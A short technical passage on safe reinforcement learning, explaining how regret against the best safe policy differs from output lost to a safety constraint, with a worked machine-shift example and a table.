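Regret compares the learner with the best safe policy, so it does not include reward that could only be earned by violating the safety constraint. Even a learner with complete knowledge would have to give up that reward.

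The machine shows how large this reward can be. If each shift starts cool, full power throughout would produce 30,000 units over 10,000 shifts. This total divides as follows:

| | Margin 0.4 | Margin 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Output that the limit rules out | 11,600 | 24,400 |
| Output of the best safe policy | 18,400 | 5,600 |

The second row also gives the highest regret a safe learner can have, which it reaches by idling throughout. The tight margin raises the theoretical regret bound but lowers the highest regret that can occur, because there is less safe output to miss. If idling had a cost of exactly 0.5, it would be the only permitted action, so a learner that idled forever would have no regret even though the plant would produce nothing.

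If the limit excludes a better policy, the output lost to it grows in proportion to the number of shifts, while the regret of a good safe learner grows only with the square root of that number. In a long enough run, the lost output therefore exceeds the regret. A designer choosing a threshold needs to estimate this loss separately, because low regret does not show that the loss is acceptable.

Regret also depends on which policies count as safe. For the cool machine that can only idle or run at full power, always idling has no regret under the deterministic constraint but a regret of 2/3 in a one-hour shift under the randomised constraint.
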